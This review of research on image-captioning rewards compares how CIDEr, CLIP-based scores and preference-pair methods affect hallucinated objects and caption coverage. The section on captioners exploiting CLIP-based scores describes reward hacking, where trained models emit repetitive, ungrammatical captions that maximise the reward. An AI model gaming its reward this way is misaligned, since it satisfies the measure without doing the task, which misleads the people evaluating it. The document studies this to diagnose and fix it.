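The method of generating test captions affected how often the captioners hallucinated. Rohrbach and colleagues used beam search, which keeps several promising partial captions at each step (here five) instead of only the best one. This reduced hallucination for every captioner with ordinary training but sometimes increased it after self-critical training. Self-critical Att2In, for example, hallucinated in 12.2% of captions with beam search and 10.8% with greedy decoding. The ordinary version hallucinated in 10.8% with beam search and must have done worse without it, so the self-critical version was probably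 no worse under greedy decoding. Att2In's higher rate after self-critical training therefore reflects the use of beam search as much as training on CIDEr.

*Let there be a clock on the beach* repeated the comparison without beam search. UpDown, which has the same design as TopDown-BB, still hallucinated more, in 11.9% of captions instead of 10.1%. AoA, a newer captioner, went from 9.1% to 9.6%, a change too small to mean much. So beam search does not explain the whole effect, but the increases were smaller than TopDown's.

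The same study suggests that hallucination also depends on how reliably the captioner identifies the objects in a picture. When the researchers gave UpDown a list of detected objects as extra input, its hallucinations fell from 6.4% to 5.9% during self-critical training, while CIDEr rose from 112.7 to 124.7. This fits the arithmetic above, since a captioner that identifies most objects reliably has fewer uncertain ones to guess at. AoA fits less well, because its hallucinations rose from 7.1% to 7.8% even with the list. The paper's general conclusion that self-critical training increases hallucination is too strong for its own results.

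Hallucination also increased after self-critical training in two captioners designed to avoid it, CIIC and COS-Net, according to results in *Mitigating Open-Vocabulary Caption Hallucinations* (Ben-Kish, Yanuka and colleagues, 2023). CIIC's CIDEr rose from 119.0 to 133.1, while the share of its captions containing a hallucinated object rose from 5.3% to 7.7%. For COS-Net, CIDEr rose from 127.4 to 141.1 and the share of captions with a hallucinated object rose from 4.7% to 6.8%.

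### Larger pre-trained captioners

By 2022, researchers had trained the leading captioners on millions of images with text before fine-tuning them on COCO. In *Plausible May Not Be Faithful*, Dai, Liu and colleagues (2022) tested whether self-critical training still increased hallucination in such models. They used COCO and NoCaps, a dataset with many kinds of objects that COCO's captions do not cover. For NoCaps, they extended CHAIR to 139 object categories.

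| Captioner | Test images | CIDEr | CHAIRs (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| OSCAR Base | COCO | 117.6 → 134.2 | 13.0 → 13.5 |
| VinVL Base | COCO | 129.3 → 140.4 | 10.0 → 10.9 |
| VinVL Large | COCO | 130.8 → 140.9 | 10.5 → 10.6 |
| OFA Large | COCO | 140.5 → 149.5 | 8.9 → 8.1 |
| VinVL Base | NoCaps, unfamiliar objects | 83.1 → 87.5 | 21.2 → 32.1 |
| OFA Large | NoCaps, unfamiliar objects | 103.2 → 113.1 | 10.2 → 12.4 |

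On COCO, the effect almost disappears. CIDEr rose by 9 to 17 points, but none of the four captioners changed in accuracy by more than chance could produce. OFA, the strongest of the four, became slightly more accurate.

On the unfamiliar images, however, nearly a third of VinVL Base's captions contained an invented object after self-critical training, compared with about a fifth before. Its CIDEr on the same images rose by 4.4 points, so anyone who looked only at CIDEr would have seen an improvement. VinVL had correctly described one image as "A green waste container with a face painted on it", but the version trained on CIDEr described the face as a picture of a dog. OFA added a mirror to a chest of drawers that had none.

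Dai and colleagues suggest that this training makes models more likely to name details they cannot see clearly, especially when the objects are unfamiliar. This is plausible and agrees with what happened to UpDown when it had a list of objects. They also speculate that CIDEr draws captions towards the references in a shared space of images and text. This cannot be right as stated, because CIDEr compares n-gram counts and uses no such space.

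### Adding a faithfulness term to the reward

If the reward is too lenient towards inventions, the obvious remedy is to add a penalty for them. *Reinforced Video Captioning with Entailment Rewards* (2017) did this for short descriptions of videos. Among the captions that the model sampled in training, some incorrect ones had a misleadingly high CIDEr. The remedy uses a second network that estimates the probability that a human reference entails the caption, meaning that the caption must be true if the reference is. When this probability $\mathrm{Ent}$ is below a threshold $\tau$, the caption loses a fixed amount $\lambda$:

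$$r = \begin{cases} \mathrm{CIDEr} - \lambda & \text{if } \mathrm{Ent} < \tau \\ \mathrm{CIDEr} & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

The same paper contains some evidence in CIDEr's favour. Of the caption scores tried as rewards, plain CIDEr improved both human evaluation and automatic scores the most. Each video had 20 to 40 references, far more than COCO's five per image, which probably helped.

Ben-Kish and colleagues built a more elaborate reward for images, called MOCHa, which does not use CIDEr. Its adequacy part is BERTScore, which compares a caption with the references through a language model's word vectors and so gives credit for synonyms. Its fidelity part is $1 - 2p$, where $p$ is a network's estimate of the probability that the caption contradicts a reference. MOCHa weights the two equally and, unlike self-critical training, has a KL penalty. The researchers then removed one part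 at a time and trained the captioner BLIP-Large with the rest.

| BLIP-Large | CIDEr | CHAIRs (%) | CHAIRi (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before this training | 138.4 | 3.5 | 2.3 |
| Full reward | 139.6 | 3.1 | 2.1 |
| Without the fidelity part | 142.3 | 4.4 | 2.8 |
| Without the adequacy part | 132.9 | 2.3 | 1.5 |
| Without the KL penalty | 98.9 | 1.9 | 1.4 |

The version without the fidelity part has the highest CIDEr in the table and also the most hallucination. Rohrbach and colleagues had found the same pattern in a weaker captioner with a reward based on n-grams instead of meaning. Rewarding similarity to the references seems to be the problem, whether the reward compares exact words or word vectors.

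With the fidelity part included, both figures improved slightly on the starting model. The drop from 3.5% to 3.1% is about 20 captions in 5,000 and could be chance. On OpenCHAIR, which covers far more kinds of objects, the hallucination rate fell from 19.2% to 18.3%. One reason the effect was small may be that the fidelity part checks for contradictions. A ball on the sofa does not contradict "a dog on a red sofa", so a caption can add an object without being penalised. The entailment test for videos is stricter because the reference has to support the whole caption, but it can also penalise true details that the references leave out.

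The last two rows of the table have the fewest hallucinations but the worst captions. Without the adequacy part, the captioner described people standing around an old car as "Spectators could enjoy the old fashions of the fifties". Without the KL penalty, it called a painting of oranges and a pitcher "a painting of some items". Such captions avoid hallucination because they describe almost nothing in the image, and their low CIDEr does reflect a real fault.

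Hallucination rates can be compared within each of these studies but not between them. On the same COCO test split, Ben-Kish and colleagues found a hallucinated object in 3.5% of BLIP-Large's captions, while Dai and colleagues found one in 8.8% of captions from a model of the same name.

### Newer models

All these captioners date from 2023 or earlier, and no study seems to have compared a model from 2025 or 2026 in the same way, before and after training with CIDEr as the reward.

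Training for CIDEr continued on somewhat larger models. In *Direct Metric Optimization for Image Captioning through Reward-Weighted Augmented Data Utilization*, Takada, Suzuki and colleagues (2024) found a way to do it with less computation. They collected extra captions for each training image by translating the human captions into French and back, paraphrasing them with a language model and sampling from a larger captioner. They computed each caption's CIDEr in advance and used it as the caption's weight in ordinary training, so the model never had to generate text during training. The 2.7-billion-parameter version of BLIP-2 reached a CIDEr of 138.3 on COCO with this method, against 132.2 with ordinary fine-tuning. They evaluated the results with CIDEr, BLEU-4, METEOR, ROUGE-L (another word-overlap score) and SPICE, none of which counts hallucinations.

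The closest recent experiment is in *Metric-Driven Reinforcement Learning for Object Hallucination Reduction in LVLM-Based Image Captioning* (Nguyen, Yoon and colleagues, 2026), which trained InstructBLIP, a 2023 model, to write detailed descriptions of COCO images, with a reward for naming the right objects. This cut CHAIRi from 25.8% to 6.8%. Adding BERTScore and METEOR to the reward then raised BLEU, which measures n-gram overlap, from 1.5 to 6.6 and left CHAIRi almost unchanged at 6.9%. The object reward was present throughout and may have prevented a loss of object accuracy, so the experiment does not show what a reward for n-grams would do by itself.

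CIDEr-D would also be poorly suited as a reward for models that write long descriptions. Because of its length penalty, the sampled caption and the default one would both score close to zero. Only much shorter samples would have a clear advantage, so self-critical training would first teach the model to write less. Nguyen and colleagues similarly expected METEOR to favour short captions where the references are short, so they gave it only a tenth of BERTScore's weight.

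## Preference pairs ranked by an automatic caption score

Self-critical training uses a caption score as the reward in reinforcement learning. A simpler use of the score is to pick the better of two captions, which gives a preference pair for training the model with DPO or a similar method. This requires no human labelling, and the pairs are on-policy if the model generates the captions itself. However, any fault in the score carries over into the labels.

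### DiCO: one winner and four losers

Moratelli and colleagues call their version DiCO (Direct CLIP-based Optimization). They applied it to a small captioner first trained in the ordinary way on COCO's human captions. At each training step, the captioner generates five captions of an image by beam search, and a program scores them. The highest-scoring caption is the winner and the other four are losers.

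The losers do not count equally. If $E$ is the score, $y_w$ the winner and $y_i$ one of the $k$ losers, the weight of that loser is

$$\gamma_i = \frac{\exp\big((E(y_w)-E(y_i))/\tau\big)}{\sum_{j=1}^{k}\exp\big((E(y_w)-E(y_j))/\tau\big)}$$

The weights add up to one, and captions further below the winner get more. The constant $\tau$ controls how much more. For CLIP-based scores Moratelli and colleagues set it to 1/300, because these scores hardly differ between similar captions. In an invented example where the winner has a PAC-S of 0.850, the weights come out like this:

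| Loser's PAC-S | Gap to the winner | Weight |
|---|---|---|
| 0.848 | 0.002 | 0.02 |
| 0.845 | 0.005 | 0.04 |
| 0.840 | 0.010 | 0.17 |
| 0.835 | 0.015 | 0.77 |

The worst caption accounts for about three quarters of the comparison, although its score is only 0.015 lower. For CIDEr, which separates similar captions more clearly, $\tau$ is 1.

The loss follows from the same derivation as DPO's, with a weighted average over the losers where DPO has a single worse caption. This captioner takes no prompt, so the image $v$ is its only input:

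$$\mathcal{L} = -\log\sigma\!\left(\beta\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y_w\mid v)}{\pi_0(y_w\mid v)} - \beta\sum_{i=1}^{k}\gamma_i\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y_i\mid v)}{\pi_0(y_i\mid v)}\right)$$

With one losing caption, this loss is exactly the DPO loss. The weighting made little difference. When Moratelli and colleagues gave all four losing captions the same weight, PAC-S after training was 0.875 instead of 0.877.

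### The same method with two rewards

DiCO is useful for judging CIDEr because Moratelli and colleagues trained the same captioner using different scores to choose the winning caption. They also ran self-critical training with each score.

| Training | Score used | CIDEr | CLIP-S | PAC-S |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | – | 126.6 | 0.758 | 0.831 |
| DiCO | CIDEr | 144.2 | 0.756 | 0.831 |
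| Self-critical | CIDEr | 143.3 | 0.750 | 0.826 |
| DiCO | PAC-S | 89.1 | 0.812 | 0.877 |
| Self-critical | PAC-S | 51.1 | 0.805 | 0.862 |
| DiCO | CLIP-S | 82.6 | 0.837 | 0.856 |
| Self-critical | CLIP-S | 1.1 | 0.865 | 0.834 |

With CIDEr as the score, DiCO gained almost 18 points and ended up about level with self-critical training; the 0.9-point difference between them could easily come from chance. DiCO's sentences do seem better formed. In the published examples, the self-critical captioner sometimes stops mid-phrase, as in "A woman laying on a blanket under an umbrella on a", where DiCO's caption ends "on the beach". Such fragments lower CIDEr so little that the two captioners have nearly the same score.

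CIDEr rose by those 18 points, but neither CLIP-S nor PAC-S improved. The captions moved closer to the wording of the references but, as measured by these two scores, did not match the images any better.

Choosing the winning caption by PAC-S raised PAC-S but lowered CIDEr by 37 points, to 89.1. Part of that drop came from using four losing captions per winner. With only one, CIDEr was 109.5 and PAC-S was 0.861. Adding losers raised PAC-S and lowered CIDEr, and Moratelli and colleagues chose four because that gave the best scores on the measures that do not use references. A larger $\beta$, which keeps the captioner closer to the starting model, also kept CIDEr above 100.

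### What people thought of the captions

A fall of 37 points would normally count as a serious failure. To check whether people agreed, Moratelli and colleagues had more than 50 users compare captions from the PAC-S version with captions from other models for COCO test images. Users judged which caption would be more helpful to someone who cannot see the image, and which was more grammatical and matched the image better. A tie gave each caption half a point.

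| Other model | CIDEr | More helpful than DiCO | More correct than DiCO |
|---|---|---|---|
| BLIP-2 | 145.8 | 49.1% | 48.6% |
| SmallCap | 119.7 | 27.8% | 36.1% |
| MiniGPT-v2 | 80.4 | 33.3% | 42.9% |
| Self-critical, PAC-S | 51.1 | 44.6% | 40.6% |
| ZeroCap | 15.1 | 20.3% | 27.8% |

Users had no clear preference between BLIP-2 and DiCO, although BLIP-2's CIDEr score was 57 points higher. They clearly preferred DiCO to SmallCap, which scored 31 points higher than DiCO. The study collected about 3,000 evaluations comparing DiCO with seven alternatives. If these were spread evenly, each preference percentage has a margin of error of about five percentage points, so the BLIP-2 result is compatible with a small preference either way but not a large one.

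GPT-3.5 also compared the captions, using the human reference captions but not the image. It rated SmallCap level with DiCO, at 50.0%, although people had preferred DiCO by a wide margin. One would expect this disagreement if DiCO's captions contain details that people find useful but the COCO writers left out.

The study is good evidence that people do not necessarily judge captions to be worse when their CIDEr scores are much lower. It provides little evidence about hallucination, because nobody counted invented objects in the captions. The correctness question is the closest measure, but it combines grammar with accuracy, so a caption could score well by being fluent. Moratelli and colleagues show that DiCO's captioner described balloons as kites and a seal as a stuffed animal, and they note that it can rely on learned patterns when the main subject is unclear.

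BLIP-2 is also a much larger model trained on far more data, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of the reward. Users could like a large model tuned to COCO's style and a small one tuned to PAC-S equally, but for different reasons. Asking users to compare two versions of DiCO, one trained with CIDEr and one with PAC-S, would have been a cleaner test, but the study did not include that pairing.

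It is also unclear which of the two versions would hallucinate fewer objects. *Positive-Augmented Contrastive Learning for Vision-and-Language Evaluation and Training* (2024) tested PAC-S++ on 8,000 images from FOIL, the test in which the false caption has one wrong noun. PAC-S++ scored the true caption higher in 90.2% of pairs, compared with 85.7% for CIDEr with one reference and 94.1% with four. FOIL makes CIDEr look better than it is, but these figures give no reason to assume that a reward based on the image detects wrong objects better.

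### How captioners exploit CLIP-based scores

The last row of the reward table is the clearest example of reward hacking. Self-critical training on CLIP-S produced the highest CLIP-S, 0.865, but a CIDEr of only 1.1. A grammar checker accepted only 2.6% of the captions. With PAC-S as the reward, the checker accepted 72.6%, but the captions still repeated words. One begins "A rusted rusty rusty rusty rusty rusty rusty scissors".

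*Fluent and Accurate Image Captioning with a Self-Trained Reward Model* (Moratelli, Cornia and colleagues, 2024) traces this to how CLIP is trained. CLIP can match images with captions mostly by which words are present, with little regard to their order. Repeating a relevant word or adding another phrase about the background therefore doesn't lower the score and may raise it. PAC-S is trained on cleaner captions, which reduces the problem but doesn't remove it.

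The damage grows with training. The table shows the self-critical runs on PAC-S after the first pass over the data, because Moratelli and colleagues stopped when the reference-based version of the score was at its best, which happened almost immediately. After 100,000 steps, the caption for a picture of children playing football was "Young boys soccer teams chasing after after soccer soccer goalie in background".

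CIDEr gave a useful warning about the self-critical PAC-S captions but overstated the problem. They scored 51.1 on CIDEr, 38 points below DiCO's, yet users found them more helpful than DiCO's in 44.6% of comparisons. Users apparently tolerated some repetition when the caption was informative.

DiCO avoided most of this. Between 94% and 96% of its captions passed the grammar check with either CLIP-based score, and Moratelli and colleagues credit the link to the starting model built into the loss. A KL penalty does not guarantee the same result in reinforcement learning. They also tried PPO, which language-model developers commonly combine with such a penalty. With PAC-S as the reward, CIDEr fell to 2.0 and PAC-S itself fell from 0.831 to 0.790, so PPO failed to optimise the reward rather than hacking it.

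Another remedy is to repair the score. For Self-Cap, Moratelli, Cornia and colleagues first let captioners exploit CLIP-S and PAC-S, then collected the bad captions this produced, two for each training image. They fine-tuned CLIP to match each image with its human caption and to reject both the bad captions and the captions of other images. The repaired CLIP then served as the reward in ordinary self-critical training. With a mid-sized image encoder, Self-Cap's captions had an average of 2.6 repeated words and a CIDEr of 81.4, compared with 11.2 and 1.1 under plain CLIP-S. DiCO with PAC-S and the same encoder had 1.9 repeated words and a CIDEr of 84.8, so the two remedies work about equally well. Self-Cap trains CLIP against faults that earlier captioners exploited, and a captioner trained for longer might exploit new ones.

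### CHAIR-DPO: fewer invented objects wins

CIDEr and the CLIP-based scores reflect hallucination only indirectly. *Mitigating Hallucinations in Multimodal LLMs via Object-aware Preference Optimization* (Compagnoni, Caffagni and colleagues, 2025) presents CHAIR-DPO, a method that uses the hallucination count to choose the winner of each pair.

The prompts and images came from LLaVA-Instruct-665k, a public collection of images with questions and answers; the original answers were discarded. The model under training, LLaVA-1.5-7B or the newer LLaVA-MORE-8B, then generated two answers to each prompt. Many prompts are questions about a picture, such as what a football player is doing with the ball, so the pairs are not all captions. The images have no complete object lists, so the object detector DETR was used to list the objects in each image, limited to COCO's 80 categories. CHAIRi was computed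 for both answers against this list, and the answer with the lower rate was preferred.

Most pairs were ties, which is unsurprising when many answers mention few objects or none. Compagnoni and colleagues removed the ties, which made up nearly 90% of the data, leaving about 70,000 pairs for LLaVA-1.5-7B. They then trained on these pairs with the standard DPO loss.

The rule for choosing a winner can discourage correct details. In the earlier example of a person, a dog, a frisbee and a bench, the caption that named only the person and the dog beats the one that added the frisbee and an invented ball, so the pair teaches the model to leave out the frisbee as well as the ball. If the detector misses the bench, a caption that correctly mentions it can lose. A caption can also win by repeating its correct objects.

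The results for LLaVA-1.5-7B show a large fall in hallucination along with some loss of coverage. All figures are percentages.

| | AMBER CHAIR | AMBER Hal | AMBER coverage | COCO CHAIRs | COCO CHAIRi |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 7.6 | 35.0 | 51.7 | 50.6 | 13.9 |
| β = 0.5 | 3.8 | 18.4 | 48.7 | 20.8 | 5.8 |
| β = 0.3 | 3.2 | 16.2 | 47.4 | 16.4 | 4.4 |
| β = 0.2 | 3.0 | 14.7 | 46.6 | 14.4 | 3.6 |

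On Object HalBench, the share of descriptions with an invented object fell from 47.4% to 8.6% at the lowest $\beta$. LLaVA-MORE-8B improved by similar amounts, but its coverage on AMBER fell from 53.2% to 49.7%.

The first step in the table, from no training to $\beta = 0.5$, halved the hallucination rate on AMBER and lowered coverage by 3 points. Lowering $\beta$ further to 0.2 reduced coverage by another 2.1 points but the hallucination rate by only 0.8, so the last part of the improvement lost the most coverage for each point of reduction. Removing the ties had a similar effect. At $\beta = 0.2$, it lowered CHAIR on AMBER from 3.4% to 3.0% and coverage from 48.4% to 46.6%.

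Compagnoni and colleagues consider this a good balance, and compare it with REVERSE, whose coverage on the same test is just 26.9%. Their comparison also includes MFPO, another preference method, which has a slightly higher hallucination rate of 4.1% but a coverage of 55.7%, above the untrained model's. A model can therefore hallucinate less without mentioning fewer objects, although CHAIR-DPO's rule for choosing winners does not reward coverage.

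In one published example, LLaVA-1.5-7B describes a woman painting a wall and adds two other people and a chair that aren't there. After training, the caption omits all three and mentions her glasses, which are in the picture. This is the intended effect, but a chosen example can't show how often it occurs. The paper reports neither human ratings nor CIDEr scores, though CIDEr-D would have been close to zero before and after training for descriptions this long.

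### CLIP-DPO and CSR

Two earlier methods also use CLIP to choose the winner, but they apply it to the longer outputs of vision-language models and measure hallucination. In *CLIP-DPO*, Ouali, Bulat and colleagues (2024) first tested whether CLIP could tell correct captions from incorrect ones. They had GPT-4 insert errors into 1,000 detailed captions and kept only the altered captions to which LLaVA-1.5-7B assigned a higher probability than to the originals. CLIP scored the original higher in 83% of cases with an added object, but in only 59% for the type of error it handled worst, which is not far above the 50% expected from guessing. Each percentage is based on only 61 to 119 captions.

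The training set contained 750,000 pairs, nearly all of them captions by small models from the MobileVLM-v2 family. It excluded long captions because CLIP was trained mainly on short texts. The two captions in a pair also had to be similar in length, so that CLIP would not simply score the longer one higher. Other models wrote the captions, so the pairs were not on-policy for LLaVA-1.5-7B. Training on them still reduced the share of its AMBER captions with an invented object from 36.4% to 16.6%, though coverage also fell, from 51.0% to 47.8%.

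The MobileVLM models gained much less. For the two smallest, the share of captions with an invented object rose slightly, from 8.9% to 10.8% and from 11.1% to 13.1%. With about 1,000 images, these increases could be due to chance. Ouali and colleagues nevertheless report improvements for all sizes, because AMBER's overall score averages the caption result with accuracy on yes/no questions, and that accuracy improved. Before training, these models wrote cautious captions that named under 40% of the objects, so they had less to gain. LLaVA-1.5-7B may also have partly picked up their more cautious style.

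The choice of CLIP model also mattered. Without preference training, the smallest MobileVLM had an overall AMBER score of 81.4. Preference training raised the score to 85.3 with the large CLIP model that the method normally uses, but lowered it to 79.8 with a smaller one.

CSR, short for Calibrated Self-Rewarding, comes from Zhou, Fan and colleagues (2024), in *Calibrated Self-Rewarding Vision Language Models*. The model writes several candidates for each sentence of its response, and each sentence $s$ gets the reward

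$$R(s) = \lambda \cdot \max\big(100\cos(\mathbf{s},\mathbf{v}),\,0\big) + (1-\lambda)\,P(s)$$

where $\mathbf{s}$ and $\mathbf{v}$ are CLIP's vectors for the sentence and the image, and $P(s)$ is the probability the model itself gives the sentence. The search continues from the best and worst candidates. At the end, the response with the highest total reward becomes the winner and the one with the lowest becomes the loser. Zhou and colleagues repeated this for three rounds of DPO on the same 13,000 or so images and prompts.

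With CSR, LLaVA-1.5-7B's CHAIRs fell from 48.8% to 21.0% and its CHAIRi from 14.9% to 6.0%. CLIP's contribution to this drop is uncertain, because a version in which the model scored its own responses without CLIP reached a CHAIRs of 24.0%. The gap was wider for the 13-billion-parameter model, whose CHAIRs was 37.0% without CLIP and 28.0% with CSR.

Averaged over ten benchmarks, the 7-billion-parameter model scored 66.6 before training, 67.5 with only the CLIP part of the reward, 68.5 with only the probability part and 72.4 with both. The formula does not readily explain why the combination does so much better. The CLIP part is typically in the twenties, while the probability of a whole sentence is at most 1 and usually tiny, so the probability could hardly affect the ranking unless the program rescales it. Zhou and colleagues report neither coverage nor CIDEr.

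### Training and testing on the same measure

The score used to rank the preference pairs, or any score with the same weaknesses, is a poor measure of the trained model, because training can raise it without improving the captions. DiCO's evaluation includes a retrieval test that uses CLIP to find the right image from the caption alone. CLIP ranked the correct image first for 50.9% of captions by DiCO with PAC-S and 31.4% of BLIP-2's, which Moratelli and colleagues take as a sign of more detailed captions. But it also ranked the correct image first for 43.3% of the captions from self-critical training on CLIP-S, almost none of which were grammatical. Since those captions beat BLIP-2's, the test is weak evidence of quality, and the user study is better evidence for DiCO.

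CHAIR-DPO uses CHAIRi to choose the preferred caption in each pair, to select which saved version of the model to keep (the one with the lowest CHAIRi on 500 held-out examples), and to report one of its main results. Testing on new images guards against memorised answers but not against a model that has learned to satisfy CHAIRi's scoring rule. Object HalBench adds little protection because it also uses COCO's object categories.

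AMBER is a stronger check because its lists include many kinds of object that the detector does not cover. CHAIR-DPO more than halved the hallucination rate on AMBER too, so the improvement extends beyond the 80 categories used in training. It could still be smaller for objects outside AMBER's vocabulary.

CLIP-DPO and CSR are better in this respect, because they used CLIP to choose the preference pairs but tested the results against object lists. For a separate test of image classification, Ouali and colleagues replaced CLIP with a related model, SigLIP, so that the scorer would not be too similar to the one used in training. Average accuracy rose from 40.0% to 47.4% for LLaVA-1.5-7B, though CLIP and SigLIP may well share some errors because they were trained for the same task.

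An independent hallucination count does not account for coverage, which fell in both studies that measured it. When Lee later re-tested CHAIR-DPO and CSR at equal coverage, the improvements on COCO were much smaller.

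## Preference pairs from human corrections and AI judges

Object lists and CLIP miss many errors that a person would notice, such as a wrong number of people or a dog on the wrong side of the picture. Other researchers have therefore built preference pairs from errors that people or a strong AI model found in responses. These researchers train general vision-language models, so some pairs are answers to questions about an image instead of captions.

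### Ranking whole answers: LLaVA-RLHF

*Beyond Hallucinations* (Zhao, Wang and colleagues, 2023) credits LLaVA-RLHF with the first use of reinforcement learning from human feedback against hallucination in vision-language models. LLaVA-RLHF uses the older two-stage method. First, a reward model was trained on 10,000 human comparisons of whole answers, with extra text about each image to help it check facts. PPO then used this reward model to train a 13-billion-parameter model on 72,000 examples.

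Yu, Yao and colleagues (2023), in *RLHF-V*, see two problems with ranking whole answers. Long answers often have different merits and faults, so annotators struggle to say which is better. Even a clear ranking doesn't show which words were wrong or what the right answer would have been.

### People correct the wrong words: RLHF-V

Yu and colleagues instead had annotators correct the answers that Muffin, a 13-billion-parameter model, gave to about 1,400 prompts. Annotators rewrote only the parts that were wrong, and each pair treated the corrected answer as better than the original. Corrected answers averaged 64 words and 2.65 corrections. Of the corrections, 41% concerned objects, 20% positions, 17% numbers and 10% attributes, so a count of invented objects would miss more than half of these errors.

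The two answers in a pair are identical outside the corrections, which leaves the model little to learn about style. Yu and colleagues also gave the corrected words more weight. In the DPO loss, they replaced the log-probability of an answer with a weighted average over its tokens:

$$\frac{1}{N}\Big[\sum_{t \in u} \log \pi(y_t \mid v,q,y_{<t}) + \gamma \sum_{t \in c} \log \pi(y_t \mid v,q,y_{<t})\Big], \qquad N = |u| + \gamma |c|$$

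Here $u$ is the set of unchanged tokens, $c$ is the set of corrected tokens, and $\gamma$ is 5. If 8 of 64 tokens are corrected, they carry 42% of the weight instead of 12.5%.

The training recipe also included fine-tuning on VQAv2, a large set of questions about images with human answers. To measure the effect of each part, people marked every hallucination in 146 responses (50 detailed descriptions and 96 answers to questions). The table gives the percentage of responses with each type of error.

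| | Objects | Positions | Numbers | Any type |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Muffin | 33.6 | 16.4 | 26.0 | 74.7 |
| Fine-tuned on VQAv2 only | 34.3 | 17.1 | 17.1 | 65.1 |
| With standard DPO | 21.9 | 11.6 | 11.6 | 57.5 |
| RLHF-V (weighted DPO) | 21.9 | 7.5 | 14.4 | 55.5 |

Half of the overall improvement came from VQAv2, which needed no preference pairs. The preference pairs account for the whole drop in invented objects. The weighting may have had no effect, since 57.5% and 55.5% differ by only three responses.

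The share of descriptions with an invented object fell by three quarters on Object HalBench, from 50.5% to 12.2%, but the share of responses in which people found any hallucination fell by only one quarter. The two tests use different prompts, but the gap suggests that Object HalBench understates the remaining problem.

Corrections were a good use of annotators' time. The model hallucinated about as often when trained on 200 corrected pairs as when trained on roughly ten times as many rankings from LLaVA-RLHF.

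Yu and colleagues also tested whether models invent typical objects more often in matching scenes, such as a chair in a living room. Across four kinds of scene, the average hallucination rate for such objects was 9.2 points higher than on all images for LLaVA-1.5 (31.0% against 21.8%), but only 1.7 points higher for RLHF-V (5.6% against 3.9%). They take the smaller gap as a sign that RLHF-V relies less on which things usually appear together. But RLHF-V invents fewer objects overall, and the relative increase was about 43% for both models, so this tendency seems to be just as strong in RLHF-V relative to its other errors.

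### GPT-4 corrects and rewrites: HA-DPO

Zhao and colleagues replaced the annotators with GPT-4. Their method, HA-DPO, starts with 2,000 images from Visual Genome, a dataset in which people described many regions of each picture. The model being trained describes an image in detail. GPT-4 doesn't see the picture, but compares the description with the human annotations and corrects any errors.

These corrections left the better answer in GPT-4's style and the worse one in the model's, so the model could tell them apart by style. When Zhao and colleagues trained on such pairs, the model eventually repeated the same word or sentence over and over. They fixed this by having GPT-4 rewrite both versions while keeping the errors in the worse one. Several rewrites of each description and about 10,000 added question-and-answer pairs brought the total to roughly 16,000 pairs.

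In the test, GPT-4 checked each sentence of 200 new descriptions against the annotations. The share of sentences with a hallucination fell from 36.7% to 34.0% for LLaVA-1.5-7B, from 47.3% to 44.4% for MiniGPT-4 and from 51.2% to 49.1% for InstructBLIP-13B. Each drop is small enough that it could be due to chance. The only human evaluation was a check of GPT-4's judgements, which found them about 95% accurate.

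The paper's headline result is much larger. MiniGPT-4's accuracy on POPE's random questions rose from 51.1% to 86.1%. Before training, however, MiniGPT-4 answered "yes" to 98.7% of these questions, although the correct answer to half of them is "no". Most of the gain probably came from the model learning to answer "no" at all. LLaVA-1.5-7B did not have this problem, and its accuracy rose by only 0.9 points.

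### Errors written into good answers

The opposite approach starts with a correct answer and writes errors into it to make the worse one. *Mitigating Hallucinations in Large Vision-Language Models via DPO* (Yang, Luo and colleagues, 2025) describes POVID and HALVA as working this way. This avoids having to find errors, but the inserted errors may not be ones that the model would make. In that case, training lowers the probability of sentences the model would rarely have written and may not correct its real mistakes. *Mitigating Hallucinations in Large Vision-Language Models by Self-Injecting Hallucinations* (2025) has the model insert the errors itself, which should make them more like the errors it normally makes.

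### An open model checks each claim: RLAIF-V

In both HA-DPO and RLHF-V, the better answer contains text that the model did not write. Yu, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *RLAIF-V*, avoided this by taking both answers from the model and using an openly available judge, LLaVA-NeXT-34B, to compare them. Each round of the method has five steps:

1. The model answers the same prompt several times with different random seeds, so the answers share a style but differ in content.
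2. A language model splits each answer into single claims, such as "The clock reads around 11:20", and leaves out opinions.
3. Each claim becomes a yes/no question, and the judge looks at the image and gives a probability for "yes" and for "no".
4. The answer's score is minus the number of claims for which "no" is more probable. Any two answers with different scores can form a pair.
5. The program keeps at most two pairs per prompt and drops pairs in which the better answer is too short, so that the two sides have nearly the same average length. DPO then trains the model on the pairs.

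Yu and colleagues ran four rounds with 4,000 prompts each, which gives at most 32,000 pairs. People agreed with 96.7% of the pairs made by splitting answers into claims, compared with 66.7% when the same judge gave each answer one overall score. After training on the pairs from overall scores, the model still invented an object in 53.1% of its Object HalBench descriptions, hardly fewer than before this training.

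| | Object HalBench | Human-labelled, any type |
|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5-7B | 54.5% | 67.1% |
| After RLAIF-V | 10.5% | 44.5% |
| The judge, LLaVA-NeXT-34B | 12.6% | 53.4% |
| OmniLMM-12B | 19.4% | 52.7% |
| After RLAIF-V, judging itself | 4.5% | 35.6% |
| GPT-4V | 13.6% | 45.9% |

The human labels come from the same 146 prompts as in RLHF-V. With a sample that small, each percentage has a margin of error of about eight points, so LLaVA-1.5-7B clearly improved, but it's unclear whether it surpassed its judge. A small model can plausibly learn from a judge with similar faults because checking one claim is easier than writing a whole description. OmniLMM-12B improved without an outside judge.

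As with RLHF-V, invented objects fell much more than hallucinations in general. For LLaVA-1.5-7B, invented objects fell 81% on Object HalBench, while hallucinations in general fell 34% according to the human labels. People still found an error in more than two out of five answers.

The score in step 4 counts only wrong claims, so an answer gets no credit for correct details. The length rule prevents the model from improving its score by writing less, but the model can still fill the space with statements that are unlikely to be wrong.

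### Why the source of the answers may matter

The papers differ in prompts, decoding and test code, which makes their results hard to compare. For POVID, the reported share of Object HalBench descriptions with an invented object ranges from 33.4% (Ko and colleagues) to 50.7% (Yang and colleagues). Yang and colleagues trained their own model, OPA-DPO, and also ran several published 7-billion-parameter models themselves, all with greedy decoding.

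| | AMBER Hal | AMBER coverage | Object HalBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5-7B | 34.7 | 51.6 | 55.7 |
| LLaVA-RLHF | 46.6 | 53.2 | 58.0 |
| HA-DPO | 35.6 | 52.1 | 54.0 |
| POVID | 34.3 | 51.3 | 50.7 |
| RLAIF-V | 16.2 | 50.4 | 16.0 |
| OPA-DPO, first stage only | 23.2 | 52.8 | 28.0 |
| OPA-DPO | 11.6 | 47.9 | 13.0 |

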